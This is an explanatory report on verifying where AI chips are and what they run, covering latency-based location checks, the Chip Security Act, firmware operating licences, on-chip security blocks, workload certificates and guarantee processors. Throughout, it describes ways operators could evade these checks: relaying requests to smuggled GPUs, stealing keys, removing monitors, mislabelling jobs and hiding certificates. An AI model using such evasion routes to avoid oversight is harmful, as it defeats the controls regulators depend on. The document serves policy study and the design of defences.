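Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A signed reply within 6 milliseconds shows that the GPU is no more than 900 km from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Landmarks elsewhere can narrow the area further.

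A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign. Every 10 milliseconds of extra delay adds 1,500 km to the possible distance. An operator can't make a distant chip look near, so a fast reply confirms that the chip is in the right area. A slow reply leaves the location unconfirmed, since an operator can make a nearby chip look distant, and somebody then has to investigate.

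A smuggler could fool Fleet Intelligence's firmware check by leaving a server in Malaysia running the monitoring program and forwarding each request to a Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen. The signed measurements would pass because the GPU is genuine, and a daily check does not need an answer within milliseconds. The detour would show up in response times measured from a landmark in Singapore.

A location check based on how quickly a GPU returns signed replies wouldn't detect a stolen key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a GPU might extract its secret key. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then sign replies quickly enough to pass the check while the GPU worked in China. They propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy,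 but only in small tests.

Location checks would be cheap compared with the chips they protect. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, which puts the servers' total at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The actual cost could be lower, since a demonstration with H100s used existing Google Cloud servers.

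In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared ways of locating chips in a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, they judged signal-based checks and physical inspections to be the two best methods, with signal-based checks the more cost-effective. They recommend combining signal-based checks with a small number of inspections. This seems right, because the methods fail in different ways. An inspector can discover that a rack is empty although its key still responds, but can't visit every data centre each day. Signal-based checks can cover every chip daily and help inspectors choose which sites to visit first.

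### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would impose by law something similar to Nvidia's company policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

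The bill defines the mechanism loosely. It can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site qualify. Infobae also lists sworn statements from companies. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the law without any electronic tracking. A separate rule would require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including when there are signs of tampering.

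Rehman, who says she has no legal training, makes two good criticisms. "Periodic" audits may give a smuggler time to return the chips before inspectors arrive, so some audits should be unannounced. The deadlines are also long. The committee's version doubled the original 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms, and stronger ones might not be required until about four years after the law passes.

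*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the Act requires mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Infobae also reports that the law would help the government find diverted chips but not disable them. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to propose operating licences for advanced chips next year.

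The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the text had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

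The chip industry has opposed the bill from the beginning. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, joined other trade bodies in calling the tracking requirements burdensome and asking for a feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association called them new, untested and potentially unworkable. Transformer also describes a commercial objection, that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

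Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's position. According to Infobae's summary, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course the company could meet the bill's requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is weak evidence on its own, since Foster wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia has since said publicly that its tool lets customers verify where their chips are, which makes it hard to defend the claim that location checks are unworkable.

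The association could still be right about chips held by smugglers. Locating a chip is easy if its owner installs the software and leaves it running, but much harder if the owner is a smuggler, because the only sign may be that the chip stops reporting. An owner could also switch a server off for repairs. If 1% of Nvidia's 100,000 monitored GPUs were offline on a given day, investigators would have to account for 1,000 of them. They would also need a complete list of the chips that ought to be reporting, which the bill allows but does not require. According to Rehman, Commerce may record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and she argues that it should have to.

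### From a list of chips to a list of jobs

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things an export regulator may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. Fleet Intelligence mainly helps with location. Knowing the location isn't enough even for export control, because some Chinese companies rent GPUs in other countries without moving any chips, as The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, explains. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, partly to prevent such rentals.

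A workload register also has to record what each chip is being used for. Fleet Intelligence already records how busy each GPU is, so the register's staff could compare those readings with the register to find busy servers that have no entry. If all eight GPUs in a server have been at 90% utilisation since midnight and the register lists nothing there, someone should telephone the owner. This would need no new hardware, and Nvidia already offers an interface through which other software can fetch the inventory, reports and alerts.

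Memory readings would also help, because a model that is ready to answer requests usually stays in GPU memory even when nobody is using it. A low-traffic version like the one OpenAI overlooked after the Hugging Face attack might barely raise utilisation but would still occupy memory.

This comparison would find jobs that an operator forgot to register, but an operator could still register one job and run another. To detect this, the monitoring program would have to report the hash of each container image, and preferably of the model's weights, to be checked against the register. The program already monitors containers, so adding hashes would be a modest change. Making the hashes reliable is harder, because an administrator can alter the program. The register would need a joint attestation covering both the program and the GPUs. Measured software would also have to control which containers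 can start, because otherwise the administrator could run a job that the program doesn't monitor.

The checks would also have to be more frequent. A container check that runs once a day at a fixed time has a *d*/24 chance of catching a job that starts at a random moment and lasts *d* hours. It would miss a six-hour job three times out of four. Hourly checks would catch every job that lasts an hour or more, as long as the program was working.

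The register would also need a named contact for each job. Fleet Intelligence records which organisation enrolled a server, but a neocloud's servers run jobs for many customers. The provider would have to record which customer has which GPUs, and the customer would have to name someone who can stop the job. Both may object to sharing this information with Nvidia, which runs the service, or with a government.

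Finally, the service can't block unregistered jobs. Nvidia could give its monitoring program that power, but this would break its promise that the program can't change anything on a customer's machine. That promise is probably one reason customers install it. An owner with administrator rights could also remove the program to avoid the block. It would be more realistic to leave the program as it is and have cloud providers act on its readings by suspending customers who don't register their jobs.

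### The unregistered agent on a monitored server

The AI agent starts normally when the operator launches it on an eight-GPU Blackwell server that runs Nvidia's monitoring program. The next firmware check passes because the GPUs are genuine and the operator hasn't changed their firmware. A landmark server would also confirm that the GPUs are where they should be. The dashboard shows that the GPUs are busy, but it has no register of workloads to compare this with, so nobody gets an alert about a missing entry. On a Hopper server the readings would be similar, but there would be no firmware check.

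A foreign neocloud that Nvidia requires to use the service can likewise show BIS that it still has its chips while a customer runs an unregistered agent on one of its servers.

If the provider compared the readings with a register, its staff could notice the agent within minutes or hours and shut the server down. That would work well for a customer who forgot to register, since the customer would have no reason to hide and the provider controls the machine. On the operator's own server, the operator is the one who would see the readings. Nvidia could notice if the readings stopped, but it could not tell from this whether the server was still running the agent.

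## Chips that need an operating licence to compute

The owner of a GPU server can remove Nvidia's monitoring program and keep computing. To prevent this, several researchers have proposed chips that would do a limited amount of computing and then stop, or slow down drastically, until the owner loaded a new operating licence. The licence would be a short file signed by a regulator or the chip's maker. This would affect even an agent with open weights, which needs a chip to run on even though it needs no key from anyone.

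Nobody appears to use operating licences on AI accelerators yet. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 kinds of hardware control and graded off-switches as still needing research, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The tool that Nvidia newly requires of foreign cloud companies is tracking software, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, which mentions no licence.

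Licences already exist for other chips, such as Intel processors whose owners can pay to unlock features through Intel On Demand. Ansari notes that RAND compared this product with its own proposal for AI chips, in which an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance. An answer that usually takes 10 seconds would then take about 17 minutes, which is too slow for an agent to hold a conversation but fast enough for it to send a few emails overnight. Intel's customers chose to use its licences, but a compulsory licence would also have to work on owners who did not want one.

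### A licence enforced by firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that a chip maker could add to existing GPUs with a firmware update. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that gives the identity of one chip, the number of clock cycles it may run (the ticks that pace a chip's work) and a licence number. After the chip's normal secure boot, the firmware takes these steps:

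1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any used before, and that the allowance is a reasonable number. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
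4. It reduces the meter as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it reports an error, and the chip does no computing until somebody supplies one.

The proposal is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't have to be on a network. A data centre with no internet connection could send the regulator a list of its chips by email and load the licences by hand.

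Petrie expects operating licences to be simpler than Nvidia's old limit on cryptocurrency mining, since the firmware doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. They still need a chip that accepts only signed firmware, blocks a return to older versions and has some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these, but it doesn't show how much of that memory is free.

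The amount of computing each licence allows matters because the chip has to keep a record of the licences it has used. Petrie suggests recording them in fuses, which nobody can reset, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If 100 are free and each licence uses one, a chip with a five-year life can accept a new licence every 18 days on average. That is too slow for a register that needs to stop a job the same day. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random request at each start for the regulator to sign. It would then need no record of old licences, but it couldn't restart until the regulator replied.

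Owners of existing chips could also ignore the update. Petrie suggests that governments could make it compulsory, or that owners who refuse could lose their warranty or favourable treatment in future export decisions. The chip's attestation report could then show that the owner had installed the update and that the chip would no longer accept older firmware.

### How long a chip runs after its last licence

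Suppose an H100 runs at 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, a round figure close to its real speed. A licence worth one day of computing would then allow:

1.8 × 10⁹ × 86,400 ≈ 1.56 × 10¹⁴ cycles

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last the same chip about 6.4 days. If the regulator stops issuing licences, the time left at full speed is:

time left = (*m* + *n* × *A*) / *f*

Here *m* is the number of cycles left on the meter, *n* the number of unused licences the owner has stored, *A* the number of cycles each licence allows and *f* the clock speed. With one-day licences and a half-full meter, the chip runs for 12 hours if the owner has no stored licences and for three and a half days if the owner has three. If each licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, a chip with a half-full meter and three stored licences runs for more than 22 days.

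Operators would want spare licences to get through an outage, but anyone trying to stop a job would want them to have none. Petrie suggests that regulators could keep *n* small by demanding attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

### A security module that can refuse to start the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes putting a dedicated, hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. Where a licence is required, it would also check the licence.

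The ability to require current firmware fixes a weakness in the firmware design. If Nvidia released a version with a flaw that let owners skip the licence check, an owner could keep skipping it indefinitely by not updating. With the module, the chip would stop working until the owner installed the corrected version.

CNAS also wants chips to help users prove facts about their work, such as how much computing a training run used, without handing over private data. An owner who refused a legally required check would not get a new operating licence. A workload register could be enforced the same way, by requiring owners to prove that their chips were running a registered job.

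According to CNAS, leading AI chips already have some of the necessary parts, and the main difficulty is protecting them from owners who can open the machine.

### Thousands of small blocks

An attacker who defeats a single security module unlocks the whole chip. To prevent this, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into future accelerators. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data. The cycle for each block is:

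1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the circuit it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce.
3. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits, and checks that the licence answers its own nonce.
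6. If both are right, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and the circuit starts working.
7. The block subtracts one for every operation the circuit performs.
8. If the allowance reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the circuit stops, and the chip's results become useless.

The owner can carry the messages but cannot alter a licence or reuse an old one. The chip contains only the public key, which a thief cannot use to make licences. The scheme also needs no "off" signal. Petrie considers this essential because there is no reliable way to reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected.

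Having many blocks makes physical attacks much harder. An attacker who could disable any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, but had to disable all 10,000, would succeed on about one chip in 22,000. A flaw shared by every block would undo this protection, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. The arithmetic is right:

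10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

The size of each block is less certain. Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 of the block's 40,000 transistors. That seems to leave little room for everything else, but blocks twice the size would still use only 1% of the chip's transistors. Design is the harder problem, because engineers would have to fit the blocks among the chip's other circuits, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working.

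The nonces are also a problem for data centres that let no data out. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB at every renewal (Petrie's figure of about 10 kB fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks). Since random numbers look like encrypted data, the owner can't easily tell whether the chip is also leaking data. 160 kB is tiny compared with a large model's weights, but it is enough for passwords or a few documents.

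The blocks count operations, not time, so a one-day allowance would last about 20 days on a chip that was busy 5% of the time. The low-traffic model that OpenAI overlooked in July might therefore have run for weeks after its last renewal. Stopping low-traffic agents quickly would require blocks that also counted idle time, or much smaller allowances.

### Issuing licences only for registered jobs

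A licence limits how much a chip computes, but nothing in it depends on which program the chip runs. The firmware design checks the chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance and a signature, and the blocks check a nonce and a signature. A licensed chip would therefore run either a cancer study or an unregistered agent.

A regulator could issue licences only for workloads with a current register entry. Suppose the entry for the hospital's model lists its owner, its approved software, an expiry date and the identities of the server's eight GPUs. Each night the licensing office checks that the entry is still current and issues eight one-day licences. If the register's staff cancel the entry at noon, GPUs running at full load stop by midnight, even if the hospital's administrators do nothing or someone has moved the server abroad. The key leases could do this only for jobs that needed a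 key, but operating licences work for any model. This would also be a much stricter use of licences than SGX launch control, which did not restrict ordinary programs.

The operator could still register one job and run another. An entry for a small chatbot would unlock all eight GPUs for a day, and the agent could use whatever the chatbot didn't. The office could limit this by granting only the computing the registered job needs. If the chatbot needs two hours a day, each GPU gets two hours' worth of cycles. But the office would have to rely on the operator's estimate, and operators with honest jobs would also ask for extra in case of a busy day.

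If a customer rents a cloud GPU for the first hour of a one-day licence, the remaining 23 hours pass to the next customer, who may not have registered anything. The cloud provider would have to check each customer's registration itself.

A better arrangement would require a joint attestation of the processor and GPUs with every renewal, and the office would issue a licence only if the measured software matched the workload's registry entry. To stop the operator from swapping the software afterwards, the GPU would have to clear its allowance whenever it was reassigned to a different virtual machine. Petrie's blocks clear theirs only when the chip powers on. Petrie mentions, as future work, licences that work only for particular model weights or approved workloads. These would require the chip to identify what it is running.

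### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

Nvidia opposes any mechanism that could switch off its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which mostly summarises reporting by Semafor.

CNAS replies that governing chips requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, and an expiring licence does differ from a hidden switch. Its workings could be public, and a hacker who broke into the network would have no "off" command to send. But the hacker could cut chips off from new licences, and someone who destroyed the signing keys would stop every licensed chip within days. Nvidia is right that a licence adds a serious new target. Nvidia already guards a comparable one, because anyone with its firmware signing key could produce malicious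 firmware that its GPUs would accept.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to former congressional staff, the company told them in 2025 that chip location checks would require entirely new technology. Fleet Intelligence has since undercut that claim. This is a reason to discount Nvidia's claims about what is impossible, but it doesn't weaken the security argument.

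For China, the main issue is who can switch the chips off. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips when US lawmakers had only proposed tracking them, so they would presumably object more strongly to chips that stop working without a signature from Washington. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political and expects many states to reject it, because it gives whoever holds the authority power over everyone else.

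Supporters argue that countries have an incentive to accept these controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that reliable controls inside chips could reduce the need for wider export bans, so some countries would keep access to chips they might otherwise lose. That could persuade a country with no alternative supplier. It is less persuasive for China, which can buy from Huawei, and the register would no longer cover the AI workloads of any country that switched to unlicensed chips.

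### Custody of the signing key

Several governments could share control so that no single one could switch off the others' chips. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* authorities, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge a licence, and chips stop only if *n* − *k* + 1 authorities refuse to sign or lose their keys. If two of three authorities must sign, both numbers are two. Requiring all three signatures makes forgery harder but lets any one government stop every chip. Ansari notes that people have proposed sharing authority in this way but nobody has worked out the details.

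The keys would also be in constant use. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences per block per day. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authoriser would sign about 230,000 licences a second, so it couldn't keep the key locked in a vault and use it only occasionally. Petrie recommends specialised key-storage hardware, encrypted backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips.

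The separate batches matter because the public key is wired into the blocks' circuits. This stops anyone from changing the key, but it also means nobody can replace it on chips already sold if a thief gets the private key. The firmware design could switch to a new key through an update, but it depends on the chip maker's signing key as well as the regulator's.

### Outages and ordinary users

If the licensing office goes offline, every licensed chip eventually stops. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and backup delivery routes, including satellite links and storage devices carried to the data centre by hand. These measures cover most network faults, but not a power cut during one, because the blocks start from zero after losing power. A hospital whose electricity failed during the outage could not restart its GPUs until somebody delivered new licences. The firmware design is less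 vulnerable, because the chip loses only the licence it was using and can load another from its store.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that controls of this kind could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. The risk grows when a regulator ties licences to jobs. The regulator could use Petrie's licence application to ask about the owner, the location and the purpose, and an official who disliked the purpose could block the job by not issuing the licence. A newspaper analysing leaked documents might reasonably decide not to describe the job to the office that controls its chips.

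The usual reply is that few people would have to apply. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and they would aim controls at the handful of companies building the most advanced models, exempting start-ups and university researchers. This is a good answer for a rule about training but a weak one for a register of AI agents, because an operator with eight GPUs would be exempt. A rule strict enough to catch unregistered agents would also cover many laboratories, hospitals and small firms. Automatic approval of complete applications would help, because officials would not judge an applicant's purpose and would refuse only applications with missing information or a cancelled permission.

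### Foster's plan and the time it would take

Democratic congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Infobae adds that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Neither report covers who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether the chip would check again after connecting. A single check at the start would not stop a job that was already running.

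Foster wants to stop smuggling. Reuters reported on an earlier plan of his to prevent chips from booting unless they were "properly licensed under export controls". That kind of licence covers who may have a chip and where, not what the chip is doing. The Chip Security Act would not create such a licence.

| Design | What enforces the licence | Chips already sold | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
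| Firmware licence | The chip's signed firmware | Yes, if owners install the update | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 to deploy at best |
| Security module | A hardened part of the chip | No, though an early firmware version could come first | 18 months to 4 years |
| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | No | Years, with no exact figure |

All of these estimates come from people who favour the idea. Petrie gave the 12-month figure in April 2024, and more than two and a half years later there is no public sign of such firmware. This may only be because no law or customer demands it, and a company has little reason of its own to build a feature it has publicly called a gift to hackers. CNAS proposes to give chip makers a reason by promising them access to export markets if they add specified security features.

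Ansari cites an estimate that wide deployment would take another four years after development. An add-on might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

### The unregistered agent on a licensed chip

Under the published designs, the operator's agent runs on all three kinds of chip because the operator legally owns the server and has valid licences, and the chips don't check which program is using them.

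The result changes if a regulator issues licences only against register entries and the operator has no entry. With the firmware licence, the agent runs until the operator's stored licences run out, or indefinitely if the operator never installed the update. The security module would block the chip in either case, once any licence already loaded expired. With the security blocks, the agent wouldn't start on a server that had just powered on, and on a server that was already running it could use only the allowance left from earlier work.

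If the operator has already registered another job on the same eight GPUs, the agent starts on all three designs. It keeps running for as long as that job's registration stays valid, and the register lists the server under the wrong job.

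## Proposals to certify what a chip has run

A licence limits how much a chip computes, but an operator can register a chatbot and use its licence to run an agent. Under several proposals, the operator would have to declare each job and the hardware would sign evidence of what ran, so that a verifier could compare both with the register. Most of these proposals come from researchers thinking about treaties between rival states, so they assume an opponent with a government's resources and concentrate on very large projects.

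### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed statement of how a group of chips produced a result. It might state that a model came from particular code and training data, or that a particular model wrote a text in response to a particular prompt. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, outline how a data centre could produce one for every job. Secure boot would make sure that the same approved system software always runs underneath the operator's own programs, on both the AI chips and the main processors. The process would then be:

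1. When loading a job, the operator declares in a fixed format whether it is training or inference (running a finished model to get answers). They also declare which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the system software can read it as it loads.
2. The system software tests the declaration against the code and the data moving through the chips. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly pool their results to update the weights, and the weights are the main thing to leave the cluster at the end.
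3. It signs a certificate with a key that the operator can't read or replace. The certificate can cover a finished check, or a log for the verifier to test later.
4. The verifier tests whether the declared model, data and code meet the rules. For a workload register, this would include comparing their hashes with the job's entry.

The software has to look inside the cluster because an operator could encode a forbidden model's weights in output that looks harmless. A cluster could also mix compliant chips with others that sign nothing. To prevent this, the chips could check one another's certificates before working together, or the main processor could list every chip it is using.

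To protect trade secrets, the verifier could run its tests in a TEE or on computers that both sides guard, and take away only a short result such as pass or fail. The main unsolved problem is in step 2, since nobody has a reliable way to recognise weights and data that an operator has disguised.

### How a verifier would notice a missing certificate

An operator could hand over the certificates for ordinary jobs and delete the one for a secret job. Baker and colleagues suggest four defences, which a verifier could combine:

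- The chip counts its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. If the signed count is 15 and the operator produces 14, one is missing. A nonce prevents the operator from sending an old count.
- The chips keep the certificates in memory and stay switched on between inspections. The system software records the time since the last restart, so the verifier can tell if someone has wiped the memory by cutting the power.
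- The chips lose some of their functions unless the verifier confirms in time that it has received their certificates.
- The verifier works out how many hours the chips ran and checks whether the declared jobs explain them.

The last method is called compute accounting. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, and electricity meters show that all of them were busy for 30 days:

1,000 GPUs × 720 hours = 720,000 GPU-hours

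The operator declares three jobs, one of which is a training run of 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Baker and colleagues give a formula for the time such a job should take:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves, and about 50% is already common in training. If each GPU has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, the training run accounts for:

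3.6 × 10²³ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 200,000 GPU-hours

| Declared job | GPU-hours claimed | GPU-hours the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 300 GPUs for 30 days | 216,000 | 216,000 |
| Training run, 400 GPUs for 25 days | 240,000 | 200,000 |
| Weather simulation, 100 GPUs for 30 days | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Total | 528,000 | 488,000 |
| Unexplained, out of 720,000 | 192,000 | 232,000 |

The operator has not accounted for 192,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 267 GPUs working all month. At least one certificate is missing, or the meters are wrong.

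The other 40,000 GPU-hours are much weaker evidence. The operator may have padded the training run to hide something else, or the run may have reached only 42% utilisation. If the verifier had assumed 40%, it would have accepted all 240,000 hours. This assumption matters a great deal because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared job.

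An agent that ran on eight GPUs all month would use 5,760 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of this cluster's total, and the verifier would never notice it in the cluster's overall figures. A meter on each server would work much better, because no declared work would explain a server that drew full power for a week without producing a certificate. Cloud providers already record GPU-hours for billing, so they could start metering each rented server without new hardware.

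### Signed records of loaded code and data

Software can produce a simpler kind of certificate on existing machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that aims to give a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys built into the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, together with a new session key. The session key signs any code or data that the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

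This would help with a weakness of registering a software image, since one approved program can load any model. If a hospital's server started with its registered model and later loaded another, the signed record would include the second model's weights. The register's staff could compare the hash of those weights with the hospital's entry and ask the hospital about the mismatch.

The record can't stop the second model from running, though, and the operator can avoid making a record by using different software. Petrie and Aarne say this route could verify how someone has used the hardware but couldn't prevent them from breaking the rules. They suggest pairing it with a firmware licence that the regulator would renew only after auditors received satisfactory records.

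Reading the logs also takes time from skilled engineers and may expose the developer's methods. One alternative is to keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box. For routine checks, software could inspect the logs inside the TEE and sign a certificate that gives only the result.

Both this route and workload certificates depend on the security of chips that manufacturers designed mainly for speed. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, according to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers can fix some such flaws with new firmware, but not those in the circuits, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne think signed records may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle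 to hide a major effort to defeat them, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with sole access to the machines.

### A processor that checks the accelerator's work

The most ambitious proposal adds a second, much simpler chip to monitor the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, calls such systems flexHEGs. The second chip, a "guarantee processor", would sit between the accelerator and everything else, in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. It would have access to the instructions and data going in and out, and to some of the accelerator's internal state. The processor could sign statements about the work, and its owner or a group of governments could also program it to block work that broke agreed rules.

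A set number of the authorised parties could change the rules by signing a firmware update. The processor might also block the accelerator if its owner missed the deadline for an update, typically three months.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to check a job. In the most thorough one, the developer declares every operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending a block to another GPU. The processor links these operations into a graph that shows how each result was produced. It then recalculates randomly chosen pieces to check that the accelerator did what the developer declared. A processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power could keep up with one of that GPU's 192 computing units.

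The declarations would take up little space on a small server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels (small GPU programs) a second, and that describing each kernel takes about 1 kB. Eight GPUs would produce 80 kB a second, or about 7 GB a day. A job on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1 GB a second, too much for each processor to store, so the processors would have to divide the checking.

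### What this adds to a licence

An ordinary operating licence lets a chip run regardless of the job, but a guarantee processor could check the job too. For example, the register's staff could sign a permission that contains the hash of a hospital's approved weights. The processor could then hash the weights as they arrive and block any others from reaching the GPU. Petrie and colleagues describe similar rules, such as letting a model run only on specified devices or only with its safeguards in place.

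Petrie and Aarne want the processor to have a reliable clock, which would also improve expiry by letting a permission end at a set time, however little work the agent had done.

The staff could also find running jobs if the processor reported each one when it started. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which processors must request permission from an outside authority before their GPUs can exchange data. Before a job began, that authority would learn which chips would work together on it, but it would not learn of an agent running on a single GPU, which would not need permission.

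A government might want to know what another country's chips are licensed to run without having the power to switch them off. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator's own designated chips approve the licences and an outside verifier watches the requests. The verifier could see what the operator had licensed but couldn't veto it.

### The cost in performance and privacy

Encrypting everything that passes between accelerators would take extra hardware and power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that strong encryption needs about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 GB a second with its neighbours over NVLink and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting all of that traffic would take:

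900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4% of its computing power

Also encrypting traffic between the GPU and its own memory would take about 11%, while encrypting only the GPU's ordinary connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept 1–2% in extra cost in typical cases, about 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. In April 2026 Ansari called the performance loss from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open question that the published literature had not addressed.

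The processor would have access to nearly everything, including the weights and users' prompts, but it could check compliance with the rules locally and release only a signed result. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), promises that the design would never involve "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review. It also calls for the design to be open source, so that owners and governments can look for hidden functions.

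That promise of privacy works well for a rule such as "no model above this size", which a chip can enforce without reporting anything. It works less well for a register whose staff need to know where a job is running. The chip would have to send out at least the job's entry number and the server's identity, and an owner who could block that message could hide the job. Requiring the chip to send the message before it can compute would fix this, but would sacrifice the privacy that the design offers.

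### Prototypes and readiness

The 2024 interim report described a proof of concept that its builders were assembling from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which was the cost of the AI processor. They did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that measures power use at high resolution. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes and can help identify the type of job, but they don't show whether the job is registered.

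Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. A version built into the accelerator would take much longer. They estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work, made up of one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI.

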